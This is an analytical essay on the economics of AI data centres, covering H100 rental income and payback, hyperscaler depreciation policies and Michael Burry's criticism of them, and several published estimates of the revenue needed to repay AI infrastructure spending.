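Zeoli's rents are not especially high. His second-year figure implies about $3.30 an hour, below the average of about $3.80 in SemiAnalysis' composite over that period. He slightly understates running costs, because an owner pays for data-centre space whether or not the chip is busy. Charging 40 cents for every hour of the year lowers the six-year total by about $6,300.

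Using short-notice rents matters far more, since most chips are rented under longer contracts. The middle column of the table below changes only the rent in the first three years, setting it at each renewal to the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' one-year range, which was about $2.98 in late 2023, $2.15 in late 2024 and $1.75 in late 2025. This understates the chip's income, because a customer with a one-year contract pays for idle hours as well as busy ones. The last column therefore assumes that the chip earns rent and incurs costs for all 8,760 hours of the year.

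| | Short-notice rents, 70% of hours (Zeoli) | One-year contracts, 70% of hours | One-year contracts, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $32,500 | $15,800 | $22,600 |
| Year 2 | $17,800 | $10,700 | $15,300 |
| Year 3 | $14,700 | $8,300 | $11,800 |
| Each of years 4–6 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $17,100 |
| Six-year total | $101,000 | $70,700 | $101,000 |
| Time to repay $40,000 | 1 year 5 months | 3 years 5 months | 2 years 2 months |
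| Six-year total in today's money, at a 10% return | $77,700 | $51,800 | $74,000 |

The first and last columns have the same total by coincidence. An owner who sold by the hour received more than half of the income's present value in the first two years, while one who sold by the year had to wait longer and depended more on income from the chip's later years. In the middle column, an owner whose chip stopped earning after three years would have lost about $5,200 before paying investors anything. So GPUs paid for themselves within a year or two for some sellers in 2023, but not for others with the same chip.

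All three columns depend partly on luck. In October 2025, one-year H100 contracts paid $1.70 an hour, so owners could not count on $2.35 for the following years. At $1.70 for years four to six, Zeoli's total falls from $101,000 to about $89,000, which hardly matters to an owner who recovered the purchase price long ago. The owner in the middle column has a smaller margin. If rents dropped to $1.00 an hour, that chip would bring in about $45,800 over six years. At a 10% return, that is worth $36,300 in today's money, which is less than the chip cost.

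### Whether shortage rents will last

The shortage may already be easing. SemiAnalysis told clients in late November that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own AI data centres, had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell GPUs by up to about 35%, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s.

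On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A few days later, brokers suggested in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some startups had committed to more capacity than they could use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks new American limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips in South-East Asia could free up more capacity, at least for a while.

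This evidence covers only a few weeks, and not all of it shows falling rents. According to Parekh, the rent SpaceX charges fell from $15.50 an hour to about $11, which is close to the $9.52 and $10.85 that EconoTimes gives for two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, so SpaceX may simply have been charging too much. In the same week, EconoTimes recorded higher rents for the B200, the H100 and the H200, which Anthropic was reportedly giving up. But a rent index may be slow to show a glut if owners leave chips idle before they cut prices, as SemiAnalysis says on-demand providers usually do.

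In the spring, SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising. It argued that higher prices lead neoclouds to order hardware early, which tightens supply and raises prices again. The same feedback can also push rents down. Once renters stop fearing a shortage, they have good reason to give up the spare chips they were holding, which then compete with the new chips that owners ordered at the peak.

Long contracts are a better guide to a chip's future earnings than a month of headlines, because both sides have money at stake over the next five years. In October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and used a figure of $40 billion a year for its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors found that this revenue figure matches what owners get on contracts of three to six months, and that contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and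 just under half as much. Before running costs, a new data centre repays its cost in 15 months at Huang's figure. At the long-contract prices, that takes from about two years and eight months to just over five years.

If the whole discount on those five-year contracts reflected expected falls in rent, rents would have to fall by about 40% a year to justify the highest-priced contracts and around 80% a year to justify the lowest-priced. Rents have not fallen nearly that fast over any long period. A100 rents fell by 18% a year, and rents on one-year H100 contracts fell by about 24% a year even on the way down to their low. Owners must accept part of the discount for other reasons, chiefly because guaranteed income lets them borrow, and some of the contracts may date from before the shortage. Even so, customers who commit for five years are clearly not paying as if 2026 prices were permanent.

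Projecting short-term rents forward is therefore a mistake, but a chip can still be worth running after its rent falls. If the H100's rent falls from $2.95 an hour at the A100's pace of 18% a year, it will take about ten years to reach the chip's running cost of 40 cents an hour. Something else, such as failures, the end of software support or a lack of power, will end the chip's use first. If the rent falls 40% a year, it will take about four years, so an H100 from 2023 would still cover its running costs until around the end of 2030. Owners who bought at 2026 prices and have not signed a long contract are the most exposed to a fall, because they still have to recover the whole purchase price.

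## Do reported profits reflect how fast chips lose value?

An H100 that still covers its running costs in its seventh year may have lost most of its value long before then. Whether depreciation reflects that loss depends on the useful life managers choose and how they spread the cost over it. Investors have argued mainly about useful life, but the pattern of charges can matter as much when a company is growing fast.

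### How the useful lives grew

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) puts the yearly depreciation expense on $1 billion of servers at $200 million over a five-year life and $167 million over a six-year life.

Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until the end of 2019, then moved to four. The other large owners also lengthened their depreciation periods, and by 2024 six years was common.

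| Company | Effective | Change in useful life | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | Servers, 3 to 4 years | Depreciation $2.7 billion lower, net income $2.0 billion higher |
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers, 4 to 5 years; networking, 5 to 6 | Depreciation $3.6 billion lower, net loss $2.8 billion smaller |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and network equipment, 4 to 6 years | Lower depreciation |
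| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers, 4 to 6 years; some network equipment, 5 to 6 | Depreciation about $3.9 billion lower |
| CoreWeave | January 2023 | Technology equipment, 5 to 6 years | Expenses $20 million lower |
| Meta | Early 2023 | Servers, to 5 years | Lower depreciation |
| Oracle | Between 2022 and 2024 | Servers, to 5 or 6 years | Lower depreciation |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers, 5 to 6 years | Depreciation $3.2 billion lower, net income $2.5 billion higher |
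| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network assets, to 5.5 years | Depreciation $2.9 billion lower, net income $2.6 billion higher |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment, 6 to 5 years | Depreciation $1.4 billion higher, net income $1.0 billion lower |

Amazon's figures come from its annual reports, which Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* compares. Alphabet's figure adds the $2.9 billion that Computer Weekly reported for the first nine months of 2023 to the $983 million in Alphabet's own results for the last quarter. Microsoft's change was large enough that the company excluded its effect from later comparisons of its profit margins, according to the filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* lists Oracle's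 extensions without amounts.

Amazon attributed its 2020 and 2022 changes to better hardware, software and data-centre design, and Microsoft gave similar reasons. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) points out that the move to six years came before the surge in AI spending. This makes it less likely that companies chose six years to inflate their AI profits. But it means that AI chips are depreciated on a schedule designed for ordinary servers, which improve more slowly from one generation to the next.

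SiliconANGLE, whose analysts count many of these companies as clients, expects the hyperscalers to settle on five-year depreciation. Among the neoclouds, Lambda already uses five years, Nebius four and CoreWeave six.

### The split of 2025

On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its equipment lasts, and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributes the shorter life to faster technical progress, particularly in AI. Meta (2025) said only that it had completed an assessment of its equipment.

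Amazon's change affected more equipment as the year went on. It added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025 and, by subtraction from the full-year total, about $500 million in the fourth. An extra $500 million a quarter corresponds to roughly $60 billion of equipment if all of it was new, or less if some was older. In late 2024 Amazon also decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, which cost about $920 million that year and was expected to cost another $600 million in 2025.

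In the same annual report, Amazon raised the assumed life of its heavy equipment, mostly in its warehouses, from ten years to 13, and expected this to add $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025. It expected the shorter server life to subtract $0.7 billion on the machines it already owned. The changes affect different parts of the business, and nothing suggests that Amazon planned one to offset the other, but together they meant that total profit showed little effect from the shorter server life.

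Steve Cooper, who writes on company accounts for investors, doesn't think the split proves that either company is wrong. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, explains that American and international rules both define useful life as the time a company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different plans for the same machine can choose different lives. Meta's chips mainly serve its own apps, whereas Amazon's customers can switch to a rival with newer machines, so Amazon may have more reason to replace its chips early.

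It is also unclear whether the two companies disagree about the same equipment. Sean notes that none of the annual reports has a separate line for GPUs. Amazon doesn't say which servers it moved to five years, and Microsoft discloses only that its servers and network equipment last "two to six years".

### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, publicly accused the hyperscalers of boosting their earnings by extending the useful lives they assign to their equipment, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

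According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), Burry replaced the four-to-six-year useful lives in the companies' accounts with about two to three years, which is how often he thinks they actually replace hardware, and added up the extra depreciation.

A rough version of this calculation with current spending gives a larger number. If two thirds of the four hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 goes on machines, they are buying about $490 billion of them. Annual depreciation on those machines would be $81 billion with a six-year life and $162 billion with a three-year life, a difference of about $240 billion from 2026 to 2028. Including machines bought from 2023 to 2025 lowers the difference to about $200 billion, because they would be fully depreciated before the end of 2028 on a three-year schedule but not on a six-year one. If the companies spend the $1 trillion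 that Fitzgerald expects in 2027, that year's machines would add more than $200 billion to the difference.

So Burry's assumed life now implies well over twice his published figure, because spending has grown so much. But that life looks too short. Customers renewed leases on three-year-old H100s in 2026, and CoreWeave has rented out A100s into their ninth year. Shaping Tomorrow cites an estimate that a less extreme life of four years would add about $200 billion of depreciation over three years. It also reports that Goldman Sachs thought rents on A100s and H100s were high enough to imply lives of five to six years.

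Any understatement of depreciation would also reverse later. In the example above, both schedules eventually charge the full $490 billion, but the three-year schedule charges $81 billion a year more than the six-year one through 2028 and $81 billion a year less from 2029 to 2031. Profits would stay inflated only while each year's new purchases were large enough to outweigh the reversal on older machines.

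Nvidia replied that its customers assume useful lives of four to six years based on how long and how heavily they have used the chips. This is weaker than it sounds, since Burry disputes those customers' estimates. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered at a conference on 18 November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft gave much the same reason for its 2022 extension. Better software did make the A100 faster after its launch, which supports his point about how long chips stay useful, but it doesn't show how quickly their earnings fall.

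The word "fraud" is hard to justify on the public evidence. National Law Review explains that American accounting rules treat a change in a chip's useful life as a revised estimate, which managers must be able to support and auditors can test. A company that wrongly estimated that its chips would last six years would have made a costly mistake, but to show fraud, Burry would need evidence that managers didn't believe their own estimates.

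### Equal charges or falling ones

Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to how companies spread the cost over those years. All the hyperscalers use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year. American accounting rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more in the early years.

One such method, sum-of-years-digits, starts by adding the numbers from one to six for a six-year life, which makes 21. The charge is then 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. Zeoli applied both methods to his H100, which cost $40,000 in 2023 and earned short-notice rents.

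| Year | Cash earned | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $25,800 | $11,400 | $21,100 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $11,100 | $9,500 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $8,000 | $7,600 | $7,100 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $5,700 | $6,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $3,800 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $1,900 | $10,100 |

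Under straight-line depreciation, the charge equals 21% of the cash the chip generates in the first year and 56% in the sixth. Reported profit falls by four fifths over that period, though only the rent has changed. Zeoli says sum-of-years-digits depreciation follows the cash to within a few percentage points throughout.

His own numbers only partly support him. The chip earns 32% of its six-year cash in the first year. Sum-of-years-digits depreciation charges 29% of the cost that year, and straight-line charges 17%. But straight-line is closer in the second and third years. Sum-of-years-digits also makes the chip look more profitable in its sixth year than in its third, which is odd for an ageing machine.

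The better depreciation method depends on how the owner sells compute. An owner who rented the same H100 on one-year contracts for every hour of the year would earn only 22% of the chip's six-year cash in the first year and, at March 2026 prices, 17% in each of the last three. Straight-line depreciation fits that quite well. But if the contract rent had started at $2.98 an hour in late 2023 and fallen 18% every year, as the A100's did, sum-of-years-digits would match each year's share of the cash to within three percentage points. Zeoli's argument is strongest if the rent increases of 2026 are an exception.

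Resale prices are another check. National Law Review cites a December 2025 report that three-year-old H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones. Over a six-year life, straight-line depreciation would leave a chip valued at 50% of its cost after three years, and sum-of-years-digits would leave it at 29%. "Less than half" is too vague to show which method fits better, and the rise in rents since then may have lifted resale prices.

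Car rental companies have a similar problem, but they set depreciation from used-car prices and revise it every quarter. When the resale value of electric cars fell in late 2023, Hertz took a $245 million charge. Zeoli thinks GPU owners could set depreciation the same way, using rental indexes and resale prices. But the H100 indexes disagree so much that the depreciation figures might jump around for reasons that have little to do with the chips.

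### Why growth makes the charges look light

The pattern would matter little to a company with equal numbers of chips of every age. High profits on new chips would offset low profits on old ones, and total depreciation would be the same under either method. A fast-growing company has mostly new chips, which generate a lot of cash relative to their straight-line depreciation charge.

Zeoli modelled whole fleets of his H100 at different growth rates. The share of young chips at 75% growth follows from the same arithmetic.

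| Yearly growth in the number of chips | Chips in their first two years | Straight-line depreciation as a share of cash earned | Sum-of-years-digits as a share of cash earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 61% | 31% | 41% |
| 75% | 70% | 29% | 40–41% |

Under straight-line depreciation, growth of 50% a year improves the owner's margin by about nine points. The improvement disappears when growth stops, even if no chip fails and the company changes no estimates.

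The size of the effect again depends on rents. With the one-year contracts described above, 50% growth makes the margin look only about two points better than it is. If contract rents fall 18% a year from the start, the margin looks about eleven points better.

Meta's servers and network assets are growing at close to the rate in Zeoli's middle row. They cost $68.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $98.0 billion a year later, a rise of 43%, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. At least 30% of the equipment, by cost, was therefore under a year old at the end of 2025.

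Depreciation also lags behind spending because companies don't depreciate a data centre until they put it into service. At the end of 2025 Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress, nearly double the figure a year earlier. This is normal accounting, and part of the coming rise in depreciation is easy to foresee.

Reported profits already include some of the rise in depreciation. AWS's depreciation was 11% of its sales in the first quarter of 2024, 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs. Its operating margin was still about 38% at both the start and end of that period because its other costs fell relative to sales. That margin will be harder to maintain if sales growth slows while depreciation on earlier purchases continues to rise.

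### What the accounting rules miss

Cooper finds the companies' useful-life estimates defensible, partly because mistakes later hurt the managers who make them. If a company overestimates how long its equipment will last, it must later raise its depreciation or record a loss when it retires the equipment, and explain this to investors. He cites Amazon's $920 million charge as an example. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also deduct the expected resale price before spreading the cost, so its annual depreciation may be closer to that of a six-year owner than the difference in useful lives suggests.

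He blames American accounting rules for two other problems. The first is that they don't require a company to depreciate the significant parts of an asset separately, as international rules do. The usual example is an aircraft, whose body may last longer than its engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $60 of every $100 of AI equipment goes on chips that last four years and $40 on parts that last eight. Depreciation is $20 a year for the first four years if the two are depreciated separately, but $16.67 if everything is given a six-year life. Six years may be a reasonable average, but it understates the cost in those early years by about a sixth.

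Cooper also objects to how companies account for changes in estimated useful life. They leave past years' depreciation unchanged and spread the remaining cost over the new remaining life, which can produce a charge that neither the old nor the new estimate would have given if used from the start.

A $40,000 chip with a five-year life incurs $8,000 of depreciation a year, leaving $16,000 to depreciate after three years. If the company then extends the life to six years, it spreads that $16,000 over the remaining three, at $5,333 a year. That is less than the $6,667 a year it would have charged had it used a six-year life from the start. Shortening the life raises the annual charge. A chip on a six-year schedule has $20,000 left after three years, and if the company cuts the life to five, it must charge $10,000 in each of the last two.

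The first-year savings that companies report after extending the assumed useful life of their servers overstate the lasting benefit. Amazon's 2024 extension cut depreciation by $897 million in the first quarter and $760 million in the third, even though the company kept adding servers.

Write-downs are a weak safeguard against overstated chip values. Under American rules, Rajgopal explains, a company writes equipment down only if the total cash it expects from using and selling it, without discounting for the delay, is less than its value in the accounts. A three-year-old H100 valued at $20,000 would need no write-down if the company expected it to earn $6,667 a year for three more years. With running costs of 40 cents an hour, that requires a rent of only about $1.16 an hour, compared with about $3 in late 2026. Those earnings would be worth about $16,600 to an investor who wants a 10% return,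 but the chip would stay in the accounts at $20,000. Companies also usually test whole groups of assets together, so earnings from profitable chips can offset shortfalls on weaker ones.

### Rajgopal's questions and the cost of standing still

Rajgopal, an accounting professor, thinks the argument about useful lives mixes up three questions: whether companies depreciate their chips too slowly, whether they spend enough to keep their position, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Showing that old chips still work doesn't answer any of them, he argues, since a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment in it.

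People who disagree about what a chip is worth are often measuring different things. Rajgopal separates four measures: what the owner paid, what the chip will earn in use, what a buyer would pay for it and what the same computing capacity would cost today. For the H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, these measures differ widely after three years.

| Yardstick | Value of the H100 after three years |
|---|---|
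| Cost less depreciation | $20,000 with straight-line, $11,400 with sum-of-years-digits |
| Cash from three more years of use | $51,300 at a rent of $2.35 an hour, $15,800 at $1.00 |
| Resale | Less than half the price of a new one, in late 2025 |
| Replacement with newer chips | $8,300–10,400 |

The last row assumes that a GPU in a GB200 rack does four to five times the work of an H100 and costs about $41,700, which is 1/72 of the rack's $3 million price in October 2025. It excludes the cost of the network and the building. On these assumptions, a rival could buy the H100's capacity for half its value in the accounts. But while customers can't get enough new chips, the H100 earns far more than that, so its owner has no reason to write it down.

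To find out how much an outsider can learn, Rajgopal used public data to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it owns, and because it doesn't rent compute to outsiders, which makes its accounts easier to read. But rental income would be the best outside evidence of what the chips are worth, and outsiders can't see how much the chips add to Meta's advertising revenue. He wants Meta to publish a table of its fleet that investors could audit.

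His second question concerns what Warren Buffett called maintenance spending, the amount a company must spend to keep its competitive position and sales volume. Buffett's 1986 measure of "owner earnings" starts with reported profit, adds back depreciation and other non-cash charges, and subtracts maintenance spending. Buffett admitted that maintenance spending can only be estimated, and investors often use depreciation in its place. That substitution works when technology and prices are stable.

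Depreciation on AI chips could be higher or lower than maintenance spending in Buffett's sense. An owner who only wanted to preserve an H100's output could do it for about a quarter of the original price. But Buffett's definition also includes any new capacity that a company must buy to keep up with its rivals, and that can cost far more than the old chips did.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's depreciation equalled about a sixth of its spending on property and equipment, so depreciation is a fair substitute for the spending it needed to hold its position only if it needed about a sixth of the total. If it needed half, its profit for the quarter would be about $9 billion on Buffett's measure, compared with the $26.2 billion it reported.

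## How much revenue would cover the chips and their replacements?

Depreciation decides when a company reports the cost of its chips. Users still have to pay that cost in the end, along with the cost of everything between the chip and the chatbot. The revenue needed each year is:

(capital recovery charge + running costs) ÷ share of user revenue left for data centres

The capital recovery charge covers the cost of the equipment and the return to investors. The formula divides by the share of users' payments that reaches the data centre. Developers and cloud companies spend the rest on staff, research, sales and tax, or keep it as profit.

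### One year of purchases

The calculation below is an illustration with round assumptions, not a forecast. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of spending by those four and Oracle goes on AI, which would be roughly $550 billion here. Suppose that two thirds of this AI spending, $370 billion, buys chips and servers, and that the other $180 billion buys buildings, cooling and power equipment that last 15 years. Suppose also that investors want a 10% return, that annual running costs are 4.2% of the purchase price, as for the rack that the Bank of Italy economists priced, and that half of what users pay is left for data centres.

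| | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge for chips and servers | $98 billion | $149 billion |
| Yearly charge for everything else | $24 billion | $24 billion |
| Running costs | $23 billion | $23 billion |
| Yearly cost of the data centres | $145 billion | $196 billion |
| Revenue needed from users each year | $290 billion | $390 billion |

So users would have to pay $290–390 billion a year for three to five years to cover what four companies bought for AI in 2026. The next table starts from $290 billion and changes one assumption at a time.

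| Changed assumption | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| 60% of user revenue left for data centres | $240 billion |
| 25% of user revenue left for data centres | $580 billion |
| Chips last six years | $265 billion |
| Chips last two years | $520 billion |
| Investors want 5% | $250 billion |
| Investors want 15% | $330 billion |
| Running costs double | $335 billion |

The answer depends most on the share of user revenue left for data centres. Published estimates range from 25% to 60%, and nobody outside the companies can measure the share well. It probably also varies between companies, since Alphabet both develops models and owns data centres and so has one set of overheads to cover, while OpenAI and its landlord each have their own.

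The total cost depends most on how long the chips last, and much less on running expenses, including electricity. Goldman Sachs also ranks chip life first among the assumptions that determine how much capital the build-out needs.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a similar condition, that a hyperscaler's AI revenue must at least equal the year's capital expenditure divided by the assets' useful life, plus operating costs, plus the cost of capital on everything invested. The condition has no term for the money that developers keep, so it applies better to the rent a cloud company collects than to what users pay. It also spreads the cost of only the latest year's purchases, which leaves out older chips that the company is still paying off.

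### Every year adds a layer

Those older chips matter because the $290 billion covers only one year's purchases, and the purchases of 2024 and 2025 need their own revenue at the same time. The table below applies the five-year version to the hyperscalers' spending since 2023 and to the $1 trillion that one analyst expects for 2027. The calculation uses an AI share of 75% for every year, which is probably too high for the early years.

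| Purchases made in | Spent on AI | Revenue needed each year for that layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $130 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| 2024 | $190 billion | $100 billion | $170 billion |
| 2025 | $310 billion | $160 billion | $330 billion |
| 2026 | $550 billion | $290 billion | $620 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | $750 billion | $390 billion | $1,010 billion |

The totals apply once all the equipment is running, months or longer after the company pays for it. On these figures, the revenue needed nearly doubles from the 2025 layer to the 2026 layer, then rises another 63% with the 2027 layer. AI revenue has to grow about that fast just to keep covering the same share of the revenue needed.

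The revenue needed would keep rising for some time even if spending stopped growing. If the hyperscalers spent $550 billion a year on AI from 2026 to 2030, they would need about $1.45 trillion from users in 2030 to cover that year's share of the costs from all five years. With a three-year chip life, they would need about $1.3 trillion, but that would be no easier to earn because they would have only three years' worth of chips in service.

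### How little of the spending is replacement

Suppose a company's purchases grow at a rate *g* each year and its chips last *L* years. The chips that reach the end of their life this year are the ones it bought *L* years ago, when it was spending less by a factor of (1 + g)^L. Replacements are therefore this fraction of the year's purchases:

(1 + g)^−L

| Yearly growth in purchases | Chips last three years | Chips last five years |
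|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 7% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 20% | 58% | 40% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The hyperscalers are near the top of this table. Their capital expenditure could reach $780 billion in 2026, five times its 2023 level, according to the consulting firm Bain (Cooter, 2026, *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*). That is growth of about 71% a year, so if chips last three years, the companies would spend a fifth of their 2026 budget replacing the chips they bought in 2023.

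The formula is in dollars, so an owner who wanted only to keep the same computing capacity could spend less than these percentages imply, because newer chips provide more computing per dollar.

Replacement spending stays low for a while after growth stops, then rises steeply. If a company had increased its chip purchases by 50% a year, and its chips lasted five years, switching to buying only replacements would cut its spending to 20% of the peak in the first year. Spending would then rise to 30%, 44% and 67% of the peak, and return to the peak in the fifth year. The company would report excellent free cash flow for the first two years, but investors would be badly wrong to treat that as normal.

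### Other people's estimates

Published estimates of required revenue run from $160 billion a year to $6 trillion. They differ mainly because they cover different things, and much less because of disagreement about chips.

In *The 12x Bet on AI*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) used nearly the same method as the illustration above. He spread $431 billion of AI spending by five companies over five years, or $86 billion a year, and added $22 billion a year in interest at 5%. Dividing the $108 billion total by a 60% margin gives $180 billion of required revenue a year. If the spending is spread over three years instead, the required revenue is $276 billion a year. His yearly cost per dollar of spending is within about 5% of the illustration's, but his answer is lower because he started from a smaller budget and a higher margin.

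Tunguz put the hyperscalers' AI revenue in March at $35 billion and concluded that they were betting on fivefold growth in five years. Growth at that rate, about 39% a year, would only bring revenue up to match one year's purchases. He also thinks the depreciation schedules show what the companies believe about AI revenue, which seems doubtful because they adopted those schedules for ordinary servers before the boom. He acknowledges that his $35 billion leaves out the gains from AI inside products such as search and office software.

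David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, has the longest-running series of estimates. In *AI’s $600B Question* (2024), he doubled Nvidia's annualised revenue to cover the energy, buildings and generators for the chips, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. The result was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion by July 2026 (*AI’s $1.5T Question*, 2026).

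Readers can easily mistake these for yearly figures. In his 2026 post, Cahn says that one year's purchases must bring in $1.5 trillion over their lifetime, and that the total for everything bought since ChatGPT appeared is about $3 trillion. Spread over five years, $1.5 trillion is $300 billion a year, and over three it is $500 billion. In 2024, however, he compared his figure with a single year's AI revenue. That comparison is fair only if purchases stay level for as long as the chips last, because each year's revenue then has to support several years' purchases at once.

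Cahn now expects his method to understate the revenue needed, because it starts from Nvidia's sales, which leave out TPUs and other custom chips, and because memory prices have risen so much. He is also more hopeful than when he started, because he thinks AI coding tools have given data centres a clearer way to earn their money back.

In *Global Crossing Is Reborn…*, hedge fund manager Harris Kupperman assumed a much lower margin of 25%, admitting that he had no basis for it except that it sounded right. He spread $400 billion of 2025 data-centre spending over an average life of ten years, which gives $40 billion of depreciation a year. On these assumptions, breaking even would take $160 billion of revenue a year, and a 20% return would take $480 billion.

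People in the industry told Kupperman that the ten-year lifespan he had assumed was far too long. In *An AI Addendum*, he cut it to between three and five years and raised the break-even revenue to $320–480 billion, though his own formula gives $533 billion at three years. He discloses in the post that his funds hold bets against AI.

Kupperman's original figure was too low because it averaged the lives of the assets, and the correction was too high because it gave the buildings the same short life as the chips. He first split the cost into 25% for buildings that last 30 years, 40% for power and cooling that last ten, and 35% for chips that last three to five. Depreciating each part separately gives $47–66 billion a year, which would require $190–265 billion of revenue at his margin.

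| Estimate | Purchases covered | Revenue needed | Yearly revenue per dollar of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupperman, ten-year life | $400 billion | $160 billion a year | $0.40 |
| Kupperman, three to five years | $400 billion | $320–480 billion a year | $0.80–1.20 |
| Tunguz, five years | $431 billion | $180 billion a year | $0.42 |
| Tunguz, three years | $431 billion | $276 billion a year | $0.64 |
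| Cahn, 2026 | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion over the chips' life | $0.40 over five years, $0.67 over three |
| Illustration above, five years | $550 billion | $290 billion a year | $0.53 |
| Illustration above, three years | $550 billion | $390 billion a year | $0.71 |

All the estimates except Kupperman's corrected figures put the required user revenue at 40 to 70 cents a year for each dollar of purchases. They come from a sceptic, two venture capitalists and a textbook formula, but all are based on the assumption that owners can charge enough to recover their costs.

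JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year is harder to compare with the other estimates. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized*, published in January 2026, describes it as the revenue that would earn a 10% return on "current AI investments". But according to the original research, as quoted in 3DTested's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, the return is on the investments the bank modelled through 2030, and the revenue would have to continue "into perpetuity". *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns* puts those investments at more than $5 trillion. The revenue required is therefore about 13 cents a year per dollar of purchases, a third or less of what the other estimates imply.

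It looks too low. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. If two thirds of the money goes on machines that last five years, replacing them costs about $670 billion a year. The bank may have counted replacements separately, but its headline figure can't cover them. The comparison that made it famous, $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, would need to be a good deal higher. JPMorgan has since raised its spending estimate to $5.5 trillion, according to Estrada (2026), in *What bubble?*

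Bain estimates the revenue needed from the share of revenue that cloud companies can sustainably spend on capital expenditure, not from chip lives or returns. In *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), Bain calculated that $500 billion of spending a year needs $2 trillion of revenue, and thought the industry would fall $800 billion short. The 2026 update puts AI infrastructure spending at up to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. If that is 25% of revenue, the revenue needed is $6 trillion, and Bain thinks today's consumer and business markets for AI could supply at most $1.8 trillion. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, concludes that productivity gains won't be enough and that AI has to open up new sources of growth. Cooter lists search, autonomous vehicles, robotics and drug discovery among Bain's candidates.

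Bain's ratio describes a mature cloud business, and AI may not follow it. Under the illustration's assumptions, spending $1.5 trillion a year for five years would require about $3.9 trillion in annual revenue, a third less than Bain's figure but still more than twice the $1.8 trillion. Unless large new markets for AI emerge, the spending Bain projects for 2031 will probably either not happen or lose money.

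### A rack that pays for itself in a year

By contrast, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate in the Bank of Italy paper that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips repays its cost in about a year. They compared the $4.5 million cost of installing a rack with the rents that cloud companies advertised in October 2025. CoreWeave charged $756 an hour for the rack's 72 GPUs, Amazon $762 and Oracle $1,152. At those prices, a rack rented every hour of the year would bring in $6.6–10.1 million, against running costs of $190,000, and would pay for itself in five to eight months. They rounded this up to about a year to allow for costs they couldn't measure.

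To give its owner a 10% return over five years, not counting staff and software costs, the rack has to earn about $1.2 million a year, or $1.87 per GPU-hour. If the chips last three years, it has to earn $2.53 per GPU-hour. The advertised rent was around $10.50, so the rack seems to earn more than five times what it needs over five years. Bain and Kupperman nevertheless doubt that the industry can earn enough.

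This is partly because few customers pay the advertised price for every hour. Carpinelli and colleagues list factors missing from the calculation, including idle time, failed chips, the cloud company's overheads and discounts on long contracts. They think none of these would change the result radically, and some extra income from storage and networking would help offset them. Idle time alone has a modest effect, since the cheaper racks still pay back their cost in a year at 70% utilisation.

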